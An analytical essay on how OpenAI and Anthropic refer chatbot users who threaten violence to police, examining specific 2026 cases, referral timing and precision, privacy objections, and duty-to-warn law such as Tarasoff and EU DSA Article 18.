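The Florida man was a 25-year-old analyst at a bank. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by the Palm Beach Post, his girlfriend broke up with him by phone in March 2026, afraid of how he would react in person. She blocked him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers. Over about two months he also wrote to ChatGPT about her, first about the break-up and later about killing her.

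OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers passed them on, and the company made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which alerted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. According to the arrest warrant, as reported in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), the notice described messages in which the man wrote that he would kill his ex-girlfriend before the end of the month. He described his plan as a murder-suicide, said he was tracking her schedule to know where to find her, and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI does not refer cases that involve only self-harm, but the threat to her life brought this one under its rule on harm to others.

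This was a good report by the standards of the police officers in the Stanford study of child-abuse reports, because it quoted the user and gave an officer concrete claims to check.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-up, after which the chats turn violent | March to May | |
| Automated flag | Not public | Unknown |
| Human review and decision to refer | Not public | Unknown |
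| OpenAI's disclosure to the FBI | May | Unknown |
| Sheriff's office receives the records | About 23 May | Unknown |
| Arrest | 29 May | About six days |
| Release on $100,000 bond | About 31 May | Two days |
| Guilty plea and sentence | 13 August | About 74 days |

Only the steps that OpenAI controls lack dates. The six-day figure is approximate because it comes from Huxiu's account. Huxiu and The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* both report the bond, but CNN Chile reports that the man was in custody from May onwards.

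It is also unclear how close the referral came to his deadline. If he wrote "by the end of this month" in May, deputies arrested him two days before the deadline. But The Asia Business Daily dates his statement to March, which would mean that the deadline passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office received the file, and that the woman was unharmed only because he had not acted. He also gave ChatGPT a second date, writing that he would kill her when she came back from a cruise. Until someone publishes the date of the first flag, the case shows that OpenAI can find a dangerous user and get the police to act, but not that it can do so quickly.

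*Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that detectives compared the chats with anonymous harassing messages the woman had kept, and found details that pointed to him. *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* (Berrien) quotes the Palm Beach Post's account of a deputy who read the logs and saw "a pattern of rehearsal and planning" rather than emotional outbursts.

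Six days is a long time to leave free a man who has said he owns guns and has set a date. If the benefit of acting halved every day, as in the earlier invented example, a six-day delay would lose about 98% of it. But detectives needed the woman's messages, so they or another officer presumably spoke to her before the arrest, and from then on she could protect herself by staying with friends or changing her routine. The public accounts don't give the date of that conversation, which mattered more to her safety than the date of the arrest.

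Prosecutors charged him with making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to all three. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning the court did not formally convict him, and sentenced him to eight years of probation, the first two with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons, and he must complete a programme for domestic abusers and a mental health evaluation with any treatment it recommends. Berrien reports that the judge accepted the deal only because the victim agreed to it.

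The sentence resembles the safety plan at the end of a school threat assessment, except that a court enforces it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently had no such supervision.

### Why this case was easier than most

The man had named one person, so detectives could question her, and she had kept evidence that did not depend on ChatGPT. He wrote in one chat that he had texted her a threat to rape her that night, which would have given a reviewer good reason to think he was already harassing a real woman and not writing fiction. The harassment was itself a crime, so deputies could arrest him without having to prove that he would have carried out the murder.

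When a user writes about shooting strangers, the police have much less evidence, because nobody has received a threat or kept messages. The user may also have committed no offence.

The Florida case is weak evidence that the relaxed criteria work, because the arrested user gave a target, a date and a means, and so would almost certainly have met the old threshold too. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI referred a user who hadn't given those details and the police then found that user to be dangerous, but the company has not described one.

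Even in this case, the chats may have been wrong about the guns, since his lawyer said that he owned none and was not violent. The claim about guns still belonged in the referral, because officers approaching his home needed to prepare for them. He pleaded guilty to threats and stalking, so the referral was correct that he was harassing her. It was only probably correct that her life was in danger, because it remains unknown whether he would have killed her.

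The deputy also read only the man's messages, because the logs left out ChatGPT's replies. That probably made little difference here, since his texts showed the same thing, but in other cases it could matter a great deal. An investigator can't interpret a user's "yes, tonight" without the question before it, and if the chatbot proposed a role-play, only its replies would show that. Investigators need these replies, so OpenAI could include them with the messages it sends to police, even though they may embarrass the company.

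### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which gave its first quarterly count of referrals. It made more than 200 in the third quarter, an average of more than two a day. eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, which implies about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users in the quarter. At that pace, the annual rate would be a little under one per million. The rate per person is lower, because more people use ChatGPT at some point in a quarter than in any single week.

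The rate is very low compared with the violence expected among so many users. If one user in 100,000 killed someone in a given year, to take a round number, there would be 9,000 killers a year among 900 million users, or 2,250 a quarter. Even if all 200 referrals concerned future killers, OpenAI would have reported at most 9% of them. No company could get near 100%, because many killings are unplanned and many people who plan one never mention it to a chatbot. But the 200 referrals don't show that ChatGPT now catches most of the people who are about to attack someone.

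Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes some of the changes to ChatGPT that OpenAI announced in the same post. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or seriously harming another person. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly, and that it is working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account.

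Such measures can rest on much weaker evidence than a referral, because ending a novelist's chat by mistake does little harm. They also help OpenAI choose accounts for human review. If ChatGPT has ended several chats on an account, a person should read the account before the pause expires. The risk is that a user who is planning an attack takes the ended chat as a warning and moves to another chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote that she would.

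### The two cases OpenAI cites

OpenAI says its referrals are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company supports this claim with links to two news reports, one of which is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently the analyst's.

The other is a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC story about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. He allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his queries, not ChatGPT's replies, which were also missing in the Florida case.

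OpenAI presented the case as a success before any court had decided whether the accusation was true. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the accusation is false, an innocent man spent nearly eight weeks in custody and can't see his son.

The case also shows that the harm from a mistaken referral can depend greatly on where the user lives. Suppose a correct referral does 99 times as much good as a mistaken police visit does harm. Referring is then worthwhile if the chance that the referral is correct is above 1%. If a mistake is instead likely to put the user in jail for weeks, and that is ten times as harmful as a visit, the threshold rises to 10/(99 + 10), or about 9%. A company that uses one threshold for every country will sometimes expose people to harms that its reviewers never considered.

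The dates are also a problem for OpenAI's claim. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts one arrest around 20 June, and deputies arrested the analyst in May. Both referrals must therefore have come before the third quarter began, so neither is among the 200.

Mistaken referrals are much less likely to become public. If officers visit a user, hear that the chat was part of a screenplay and leave, there is no court case for a reporter to find. The user may not learn that OpenAI had referred them to the police. A lack of reported mistaken referrals is therefore poor evidence that there were few.

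According to Huxiu's article, people who fear monitoring may hide the thoughts they most need help with. Over time, publicity about arrests could similarly lead people planning violence to stop confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI would then detect a smaller share of them, even if its software stayed the same. Referrals might fall as a result, and the company could easily mistake that for a drop in danger.

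### The figures that would show precision

If 150 of the 200 referrals concerned people who were really dangerous, precision would be 75%. If only 20 did, it would be 10%, and OpenAI would publish the same count. A larger count next quarter would not show whether precision had improved. If the company lowered its threshold and made 200 more referrals, of which ten were correct, precision across all 400 would fall from 75% to 40%.

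The total may also combine reports that could help prevent an attack with reports made afterwards. After the Florida State University shooting in April 2025, OpenAI identified an account that it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police. That helped investigators, but OpenAI has not said whether its total includes such reports.

To judge the referrals, outsiders would need at least these figures:

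- how many referrals concerned a named person, how many a wider attack, and how many came after the violence;
- how many went to each country, and how many users were under 18;
- in how many cases the police found the user, and what they concluded after speaking to them;
- how many cases led to an arrest, a charge, a hospital stay, some other protective step, or nothing;
- the typical time from the first flag to the referral, with the slowest tenth of cases shown separately;
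- how many accounts OpenAI banned for violence without telling the police, and how many of those users it later learned had attacked someone.

The last figure helps measure recall, but it would be incomplete because OpenAI will not hear about every attack. The third figure is the most useful for measuring precision. Arrests are a poor substitute because the police may remove a real danger without charging anyone, and they may also arrest someone over a joke, as they did with a girl in the Tennessee school case.

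If the police report back on only some referrals, OpenAI could misjudge its precision, the share of referrals in which the danger was real. Suppose OpenAI learns what happened in 100 of its 200 cases, and the danger was real in 60 of those 100. Precision would appear to be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 100 cases was dangerous, to 80%, if all of them were. Officers probably reply more often about cases where they found a real danger, so the lower half of that range is more likely. OpenAI should publish the number of unanswered cases alongside its precision figure.

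OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and could supply the missing detail on the third quarter. Rijo reports that OpenAI has committed to including anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not said which figures. Examples chosen by the company would add little to the two it has already cited. The outcomes of its referrals would be much more informative, and OpenAI could feasibly collect them. Even if tracing the right officer took an hour for each case, one employee could follow up all 200 in about five weeks.

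## Anthropic's reports of Claude users to the police

OpenAI publishes how many users it refers, but outsiders know about Anthropic's referrals mostly from police and court records, which reporters have used to piece together individual cases. Two of these cases, about six weeks apart in 2026, began with a user telling Claude about a gun and a target, but police arrested only one of the users.

### A rifle in San Francisco and a new gun in Florida

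On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives these times, based on a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. An Anthropic spokesperson called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended" in a statement to the Standard. When the Standard published its article on 4 September 2026, police had neither arrested nor charged him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* mistakenly dates the referral to 2025.

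In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office in Lee County. About 20 hours later, shortly after 1 a.m. on Sunday, she added that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report, according to which Anthropic's software passed the messages to human reviewers because they were so severe, and the reviewers alerted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home without incident. The sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

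Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The court scheduled her arraignment for 2 November, and news outlets had reported no outcome by early December.

Both users offered an innocent explanation, so the different results may be partly due to state law. California's main statute on criminal threats requires that the threat put its target in sustained fear. Florida's has no such requirement and covers a threat sent in any way that lets another person view it. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records reviewed by the Standard, reports that the Anthropic employee who spoke to police about the rifle was not worried for his own safety. He said the company takes threats seriously and wanted the incident documented. The woman's arrest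 is therefore poor evidence that she was the more dangerous of the two.

Her lawyer could still use the diary explanation in court, arguing that she was writing to a machine and expected no one to read it. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff were able to read it and did. If that answer succeeds, the company's power to review chats will have helped turn a private remark into a crime. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), US prosecutors must also show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat, which is harder to show if she believed no one would read them.

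### Giving police the messages or a summary

Anthropic would not show the San Francisco police the man's messages, citing an internal policy, according to Boguslaw, who investigated the company's security operation for *The American Prospect*. Officers had to rely on the company's description, which they could not check. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told them the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The messages quoted in the press name only Amodei. Unless the man wrote something worse that nobody has published, the company's description widened a threat against Amodei into one against thousands of employees.

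Withholding the messages did little to reduce the largest risk that a referral poses to a harmless user, which is an armed officer at the door. Anthropic gave police the man's identity, and an officer needs only a name and address to visit. Withholding the messages also deprived officers of evidence that might have led them to treat the case calmly. Still, there is a serious argument for it, because police would need a judge's warrant to read the private conversation, and that protects users whom the company has misjudged.

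The policy also fits badly with the reason for making a referral. The police need to read a threat now if it is too urgent to wait for a court order. If it can wait for a warrant, the company could ask the police to apply for one before it identifies anybody.

Giving the police a person's entire history would be worse, especially for someone who uses Claude as a diary, as the Florida woman did. A sensible package would contain the threatening messages word for word, Claude's replies around them, and a note on how the conversation began. In her case, it would have to include both messages, because the second changed the meaning of the first, and an account of what she wrote in the 20 hours between them.

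In November Anthropic gave the FBI a chat in which a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, had threatened to blow up the company's headquarters. According to 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Korean newspapers, he also wrote that he would send explosives by courier. Anthropic included his user information, and the FBI alerted the Korean police.

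Officers went to his home on 2 December with a tactical unit standing by. They found nothing hazardous. He told them that Claude's answers had annoyed him and that he was joking. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police closed the case.

The transcript did not prevent the police from visiting the user. A specific bomb threat looks alarming whether or not the writer means it, and officers who have read it may be even less willing to ignore it. The police resolved the case by talking to him and looking around. The transcript can help police decide how many officers to send and what to ask, and they can compare it with the user's explanation.

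### Weekends and hand-offs

The San Francisco Focal describes police records that include two earlier cases from Claude chats or Anthropic's customer support. The table lists the published dates for all five cases.

| Threat | User's message | Anthropic's report | What the police did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To come to the office with a pistol, by a user in Oklahoma | Not public | June | No action reported |
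| To bomb the San Francisco office that afternoon | 29 July | 30 July | Unclear |
| Against the chief executive, with a rifle | A Friday afternoon in August | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| To shoot up the Florida sheriff's office | 26 September, with the new gun on the 27th | Not public | Arrested her; charge filed on 30 September |
| To bomb the headquarters, by a user in South Korea | 24 November | Not public | Visited his home on 2 December and closed the case |

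Anthropic made the July report to the police the day after the user's message, too late to prevent anything, because the user had set a time that same afternoon. The user had even told Claude to call 911. Claude could not make the call and replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, although the user had written that they were not in crisis. Few people could have been hurt at Anthropic's offices, but only because they happened to be closed that week. A message that names a place and a time that same day needs to reach a person who is awake within minutes, whatever its position in the queue.

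The August report took roughly 90 hours and involved only one hand-off, from Anthropic to a police department it had already dealt with at least twice that summer, so nearly all the delay must have occurred inside the company. The records don't show whether the message sat in a queue, whether reviewers debated it, or whether nobody with authority to approve a referral was working over the weekend.

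If reviewers worked from nine to five on weekdays and flags arrived evenly through the week, about three-quarters of the flags would arrive when nobody was there. The average wait, including flags that arrive during working hours and don't wait, would be about 15 hours, and the weekend would account for 80% of it. The Florida woman's first message would have waited more than two days. Weekend staff would therefore shorten the average wait far more than a second shift on weekday evenings.

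How much a 90-hour delay matters depends on the threat. If the threshold starts at 1% and the benefit of a referral halves every day, as in the earlier invented example, then after 90 hours the company needs a 12% chance of real danger to justify a referral. If the benefit takes a month to halve, it falls by only 8% in that time and the threshold barely moves. The August threat had no published date, so the slower decline may apply, but somebody had to read the message on Friday to know that.

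In Florida, the time between the messages helped the reviewers, because the first was a threat with no sign of means and the second supplied one. If Anthropic had banned the account on Saturday morning, it would probably never have seen the second message. This favours reporting first and banning later, but it doesn't justify delaying the report to the sheriff's office. The software also needs to move a case up the queue when the user adds something new. The events took place over a weekend, and the charge was on file within four days of the second message, so whoever handled the case worked faster than in August.

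The Korean case took eight days, so if the man had really intended to mail a bomb, it could have arrived before the police did. The information passed from Anthropic to the FBI, then to the Korean National Police Agency and the local force. The local force traced him through his IP address even though Anthropic had sent his user information. The eight days included the American Thanksgiving weekend. Nobody has published the dates on which each office received the file, so it isn't known how long each one took.

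### Threats against the company itself

The San Francisco Focal reports that Anthropic filed at least nine reports with the city's police in 2026 over threats to its executives and employees. Five came from Claude conversations or support chats. With the South Korean and Florida cases, there are seven known referrals from chats, and Anthropic was the target in six. This doesn't show that Anthropic mostly reports threats against itself, because reporters requested records from the police force that protects its offices. Threats against other people would go to forces elsewhere, where nobody has counted them.

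In each of the five San Francisco cases, Anthropic gave police information that identified the user, such as a name, email address, phone number or billing address, even when its security staff had doubts. The analyst who reported the July bomb threat told police that he did not find it credible, since no attack had occurred. He made that judgment after the threat's deadline had passed, so it is unclear what the report was meant to achieve.

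The Oklahoma case had the opposite outcome. A man who could not get a refund or reach a human wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible, though he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that he wrote the message and that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". He said the company did not ban him and that he still uses Claude. The August user lost his account, although his threat apparently worried the employee less.

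Some of these reports seem meant to create a record in case the person does something later. Boguslaw notes that security staff were already tracking several of the people Anthropic reported, and that the company told the *Wall Street Journal* it has a "person-of-interest process" that tracks concerning behaviour over time. A record can be valuable. The FBI closed the Parkland tip although it held an earlier one about a user of the same name, and police who can see three reports about one person may act on the third. But the company doesn't control what the police do with a report. South Korean police sent officers, with a tactical unit in reserve, over a message they described as apparently a joke.

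Reporting threats that the company itself doesn't believe also raises legal doubts. If the Stored Communications Act covers Claude, its emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger. Another exception covers disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property, which would fit a bomb threat against Anthropic's building much better than a threat against a sheriff's office. A company could therefore have more freedom to report threats against itself than threats against others.

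Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows, and that the more hated they become, the more pressure they face to "over-disclose". AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, urging stronger safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan shootings.

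Much of the harm from a missed attack falls on the company, while most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the user. If a correct referral does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should refer a conversation when the chance that the referral is correct is above 20%. But if the company feels all of the benefit and only a tenth of the harm, the threshold that serves its own interests is 0.1/(4 + 0.1), or about 2.4%. The company is especially likely to feel all of the benefit when the possible victims are its own staff.

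A company deserves more latitude to report a threat sent to it than one confided to its product, even if both are stored on the same servers. Anyone who receives a threat may call the police, and nobody expects them to be neutral about it. The Oklahoma man was writing to Anthropic's customer service and the July user demanded that somebody call 911, so both were in effect addressing the company, while the Florida woman apparently wasn't addressing anyone.

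The company also needs the police less when it is the target, because it can warn the executive, add guards or close an office on the Friday afternoon without identifying the user to anyone. A sheriff's office in Florida can't do any of this until someone tells it about the threat. So, other things being equal, the case for a quick referral is stronger when the target is somebody else.

Security staff should help protect Anthropic's building, but the people who handle threats against everyone else should decide whether to refer threats against Anthropic to the police, using the same criteria. To check whether they apply the criteria evenly, Anthropic could take a sample of old cases, replace "Anthropic" with the name of an ordinary business such as an insurance company, and give the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers refer the Anthropic version more often, they are giving the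 company extra protection in the name of public safety.

Such a check matters more because Anthropic also watches its critics. Boguslaw found an Anthropic job posting for an intelligence specialist that lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the threats to investigate. Opposition to AI is a very weak sign of danger. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that the man accused of throwing an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had written about AI's risk to humanity. Thousands of peaceful people have done the same, including many who work at AI companies. Unlike them, he travelled from Texas to California intending to kill, if the allegations are true.

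### The privacy objection

Many users write to a chatbot as the Florida woman did, to get a thought out of their heads. They may say things they don't mean because they believe nobody will hear. If a stranger may read the conversation and call the police, some will stop, including people whom a calm reply might have helped. Most of the evidence on whether reporting duties deter people comes from psychotherapy. A second objection is that users lose some privacy when a stranger reads their private writing, even if this deters nobody and the stranger tells no one.

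Companies first defend reporting users to the police by saying that users have agreed to it. The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since 10 September lets the company share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This wording is broader than the US emergency exception because it covers property and does not require urgency. The policy tells users that a report is possible, but a person could read it closely and still not know whether an angry joke about a bomb would bring officers to their home.

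Few people read such terms anyway. "Users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous," the Lee County sheriff said after the arrest. Users would learn this far better from a short notice in the chat window than from an arrest. The notice would also warn the occasional attacker, but anyone who has read the news in 2026 already knows that users aren't anonymous.

A second reply is that hardly anyone's chats are read. In the Florida case, software selected the messages, and human reviewers saw them only because of their severity. This protects users better than letting staff browse freely, though it protects fewer people than it seems to. In the invented example of a detector that flags 0.1% of harmless users each week, about 5% of them would have a chat flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.999⁵²) if the errors were random. In practice, the same people, such as crime writers and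 those with dark moods, are flagged repeatedly, so fewer users would lose their privacy, but they would lose it often. Showing reviewers the flagged passage without the user's name can reduce the harm, and they don't need the name until they decide that the danger may be real.

The strongest reply is that some threats are genuine. Police say the attack on Altman's home set an exterior gate alight at about 4 a.m. Brinsa also describes an incident at Anthropic's offices a few days after the August messages, when guards stopped a man in the lobby. He said that someone would kill one of the company's executives. Nobody who read "in his sights" that week could safely have assumed it was a joke. But neither incident is known to have begun with a message to a chatbot. The incidents slightly raise the estimated base rate of attacks on AI companies, but they don't show that reading chats is a good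 way to find the attackers. The best evidence that it is remains the Tumbler Ridge case, where staff had read what the attacker wrote to ChatGPT about violence.

Together, the replies justify letting a person read a flagged threat to kill, but not secrecy about what happens next. Brinsa, who thinks Anthropic was right to speak up in both cases, objects that its policies describe what it may do but not "who does it, how fast, against what threshold", or what happens to the conversations it decides not to report.

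### What Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, looked for the same information in what three chatbot developers, Anthropic, Baidu and Meta, say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices?*, on 23 November. Brinsa describes the paper as a search for the steps between a flag and a call to the police.

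Anthropic runs Claude as a service and can see the chats it flags. Meta also runs a chatbot, but it releases Llama models that people can download and run on their own machines, where Meta can't see their chats or report them. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI providers, including Baidu, which makes ERNIE Bot, to report users' illegal activity to the authorities. Of the three, people who run Llama themselves have the most privacy, but the people around them have the least protection. Baidu's users can expect the least privacy in exchange for the most protection for others, and they also risk being reported for dissent, which the state treats as illegal activity.

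A study of company websites can identify missing promises but not practices that a company has never described. Anthropic's reluctance to show police a user's messages, for example, came to light through a police report. Published policies also don't show how often a company reports people. Anthropic does publish a good deal about other misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies from seven areas, including cyber operations and fraud, and states that the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". That phrase doesn't explain how the company handles threat referrals.

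*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* warns that companies may lose customers and trust if they ignore their chatbots' faults. Customers can notice when a chatbot flatters them or gets facts wrong, but they see how a company handles referrals only if the police come to their door, so competition will not improve that handling without published figures. Anthropic could start by publishing the number of users it refers each quarter, the share whose target was Anthropic, and the median time from message to report. It made so few known referrals in 2026 that compiling these figures would take little time.

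## Duties to report: Tarasoff, EU Article 18 and Canada's Bill C-34

The US emergency exception permits referrals without requiring them, so OpenAI and Anthropic could choose whether to report the users in the cases described so far. Some laws leave less choice. A 1976 California ruling requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and an EU law requires hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life. A Canadian bill would regulate what chatbot companies do when a user describes wanting to hurt someone.

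These rules work differently, as a hypothetical chat shows. Over two evenings, a user tells a chatbot that they want to attack their former school. They name no victim, give no date and mention no weapon. Software flags the chat, and a reviewer who reads it believes the anger is real but can't tell whether the user will act on it.

### The Tarasoff ruling

In August 1969 a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student. Officers questioned him, thought him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then decided against further action.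 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the student killed her about two months later.

Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty applies when the therapist has recognised the danger or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. It may require warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Calling the police, as the psychologist in this case had done, is therefore not always enough.

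Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, without saying which one. The county let him go home without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat concerned no identifiable person. A 1985 California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. California therapists must also report such patients to the police within 24 hours, and the patients may not possess guns for the next five years.

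The Texas Supreme Court declined to create a duty to warn in 1999, and Texas law permits therapists to tell the police but doesn't require it. Washington's Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in 2016 that a therapist's duty can extend to any foreseeable victim. In that case, a psychiatric patient had killed his former partner and her son, then himself. He had never named them as targets to his psychiatrist.

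If the user in the invented chat had been talking to a therapist, the therapist's duty to act would therefore depend on the state. A therapist in Washington would probably have to act and one in Texas would not. In California, it could depend on whether the therapist knew which school the patient meant, and whether a court would treat several hundred pupils as identifiable victims.

### Extending the duty to AI companies

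The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge want the courts to recognise a duty to warn, and OpenAI answers that it does not have the special duty a psychotherapist has. Courts generally do not hold people liable for failing to prevent a stranger's crime. The main exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. That is why the *Tarasoff* court held the therapists responsible but not the campus police, who had questioned the student about the threat and released him but had no such relationship with him or with Tarasoff. An AI company can argue that it resembles those police, because learning of a danger does not create a duty.

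The argument for extending the duty is that people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. A phone call is a small burden compared with a death. A company that bans the user has also judged the conversation serious enough to protect its own service, so it's hard to see why it should owe nothing to the people the user threatened. Without a duty, a company that stays silent suffers little beyond damage to its reputation if an attack follows.

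The "should have recognised" part of the rule would be much harder to transfer to AI companies. Therapists have training, a professional standard and perhaps a few dozen patients they know personally. No comparable standard exists for reading strangers' chats, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will miss some real threats however careful it is. If each miss could lead to a lawsuit, the company would have reason to refer far too many people, but limiting liability to what its staff had read would give it reason to let them read less.

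One of the *Tarasoff* judges, Stanley Mosk, proposed a narrower rule under which a therapist would be liable only after actually predicting that the patient would be violent. The same rule for AI companies would create a duty once a trained reviewer had concluded that a user was dangerous. It would cover the plaintiffs' version of the Tumbler Ridge decision, in which the safety team saw a credible threat and executives overruled it, but not OpenAI's version. Reviewers might avoid writing down such a conclusion, so the rule would work only if companies had to keep records of what reviewers decided and why.

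Even an extended *Tarasoff* duty would do little about the attacks that worry the public most. It suits cases like that of the Florida analyst, who had one target. The company would have to make sure that somebody told her, whatever the police did about him. When a user wants to attack a crowd, as in the invented chat, the company has no specific victim to warn, and under California's rule for therapists it might have no duty at all.

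### Whether duties to warn reduce violence

Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that the duty would make the public less safe, because patients would stop confiding in therapists and go untreated. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. After the ruling, some states required therapists to warn and others only allowed it, and they adopted these rules in different years. Edwards used a fixed-effects model to compare changes in homicide rates within states, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%.

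Edwards suggests two explanations. Patients who know a therapist may report them could hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and therapists who fear being sued could turn violent patients away. Either way, the therapist would lose the chance to treat the people most likely to hurt someone.

The design has serious weaknesses. Edwards had data on homicides and laws but not on what patients told their therapists, so the study can't show that silence caused the increase. States did not adopt these laws at random, and some may have acted after a notorious killing or while violence was already rising. Homicide also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the crack trade, which reached different cities at different times. Econometricians have since shown that fixed-effects models can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time,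 because the models use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Suppose that people who would otherwise have confided in a therapist commit 10% of homicides, which seems high. To raise the total by 5%, the laws would have had to increase killings by this group by half. The study is a good reason to take seriously the risk that people will stay silent, but the 5% figure isn't reliable enough to use in deciding what AI companies should do.

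The mechanism also applies only partly to chatbots. A patient who avoids therapy loses treatment that may have worked, but nobody knows whether talking to a chatbot makes a violent person calmer. If users stopped confiding in chatbots, the main loss to the police would be warnings, and a duty to report could still increase referrals even if many users did stop. Suppose that 100 people planning attacks confide in a chatbot and that a company acting voluntarily refers 20% of them. If a legal duty raised the share to 40%, it would produce more correct referrals unless at least half of the 100 stopped confiding. This calculation leaves out the far larger number of people who would never attack anyone and who would lose a place to express dark thoughts.

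### State chatbot laws in the US

State laws written for chatbots mostly don't address violence against others. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol for companion chatbots. Operators must publish it and, from July 2027, report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Legislators in Washington state and Oregon introduced bills on the same model in 2026. Neither the New York law nor the California law requires a report to the police, and if the user in the invented chat never mentioned self-harm, neither would require the company to do anything.

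### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online services of all sizes since February 2024. Article 18 covers hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must "promptly" inform the authorities of the member state concerned. It must also give them all the relevant information it has.

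Article 18's threshold is lower than OpenAI's in two ways. A suspicion is enough, without a finding that the threat is credible, and the crime has to be likely but need not be imminent. If Article 18 applies to ChatGPT and OpenAI referred only "imminent and credible" threats in Europe, it would risk breaking the law whenever its reviewers suspected an attack with no known date.

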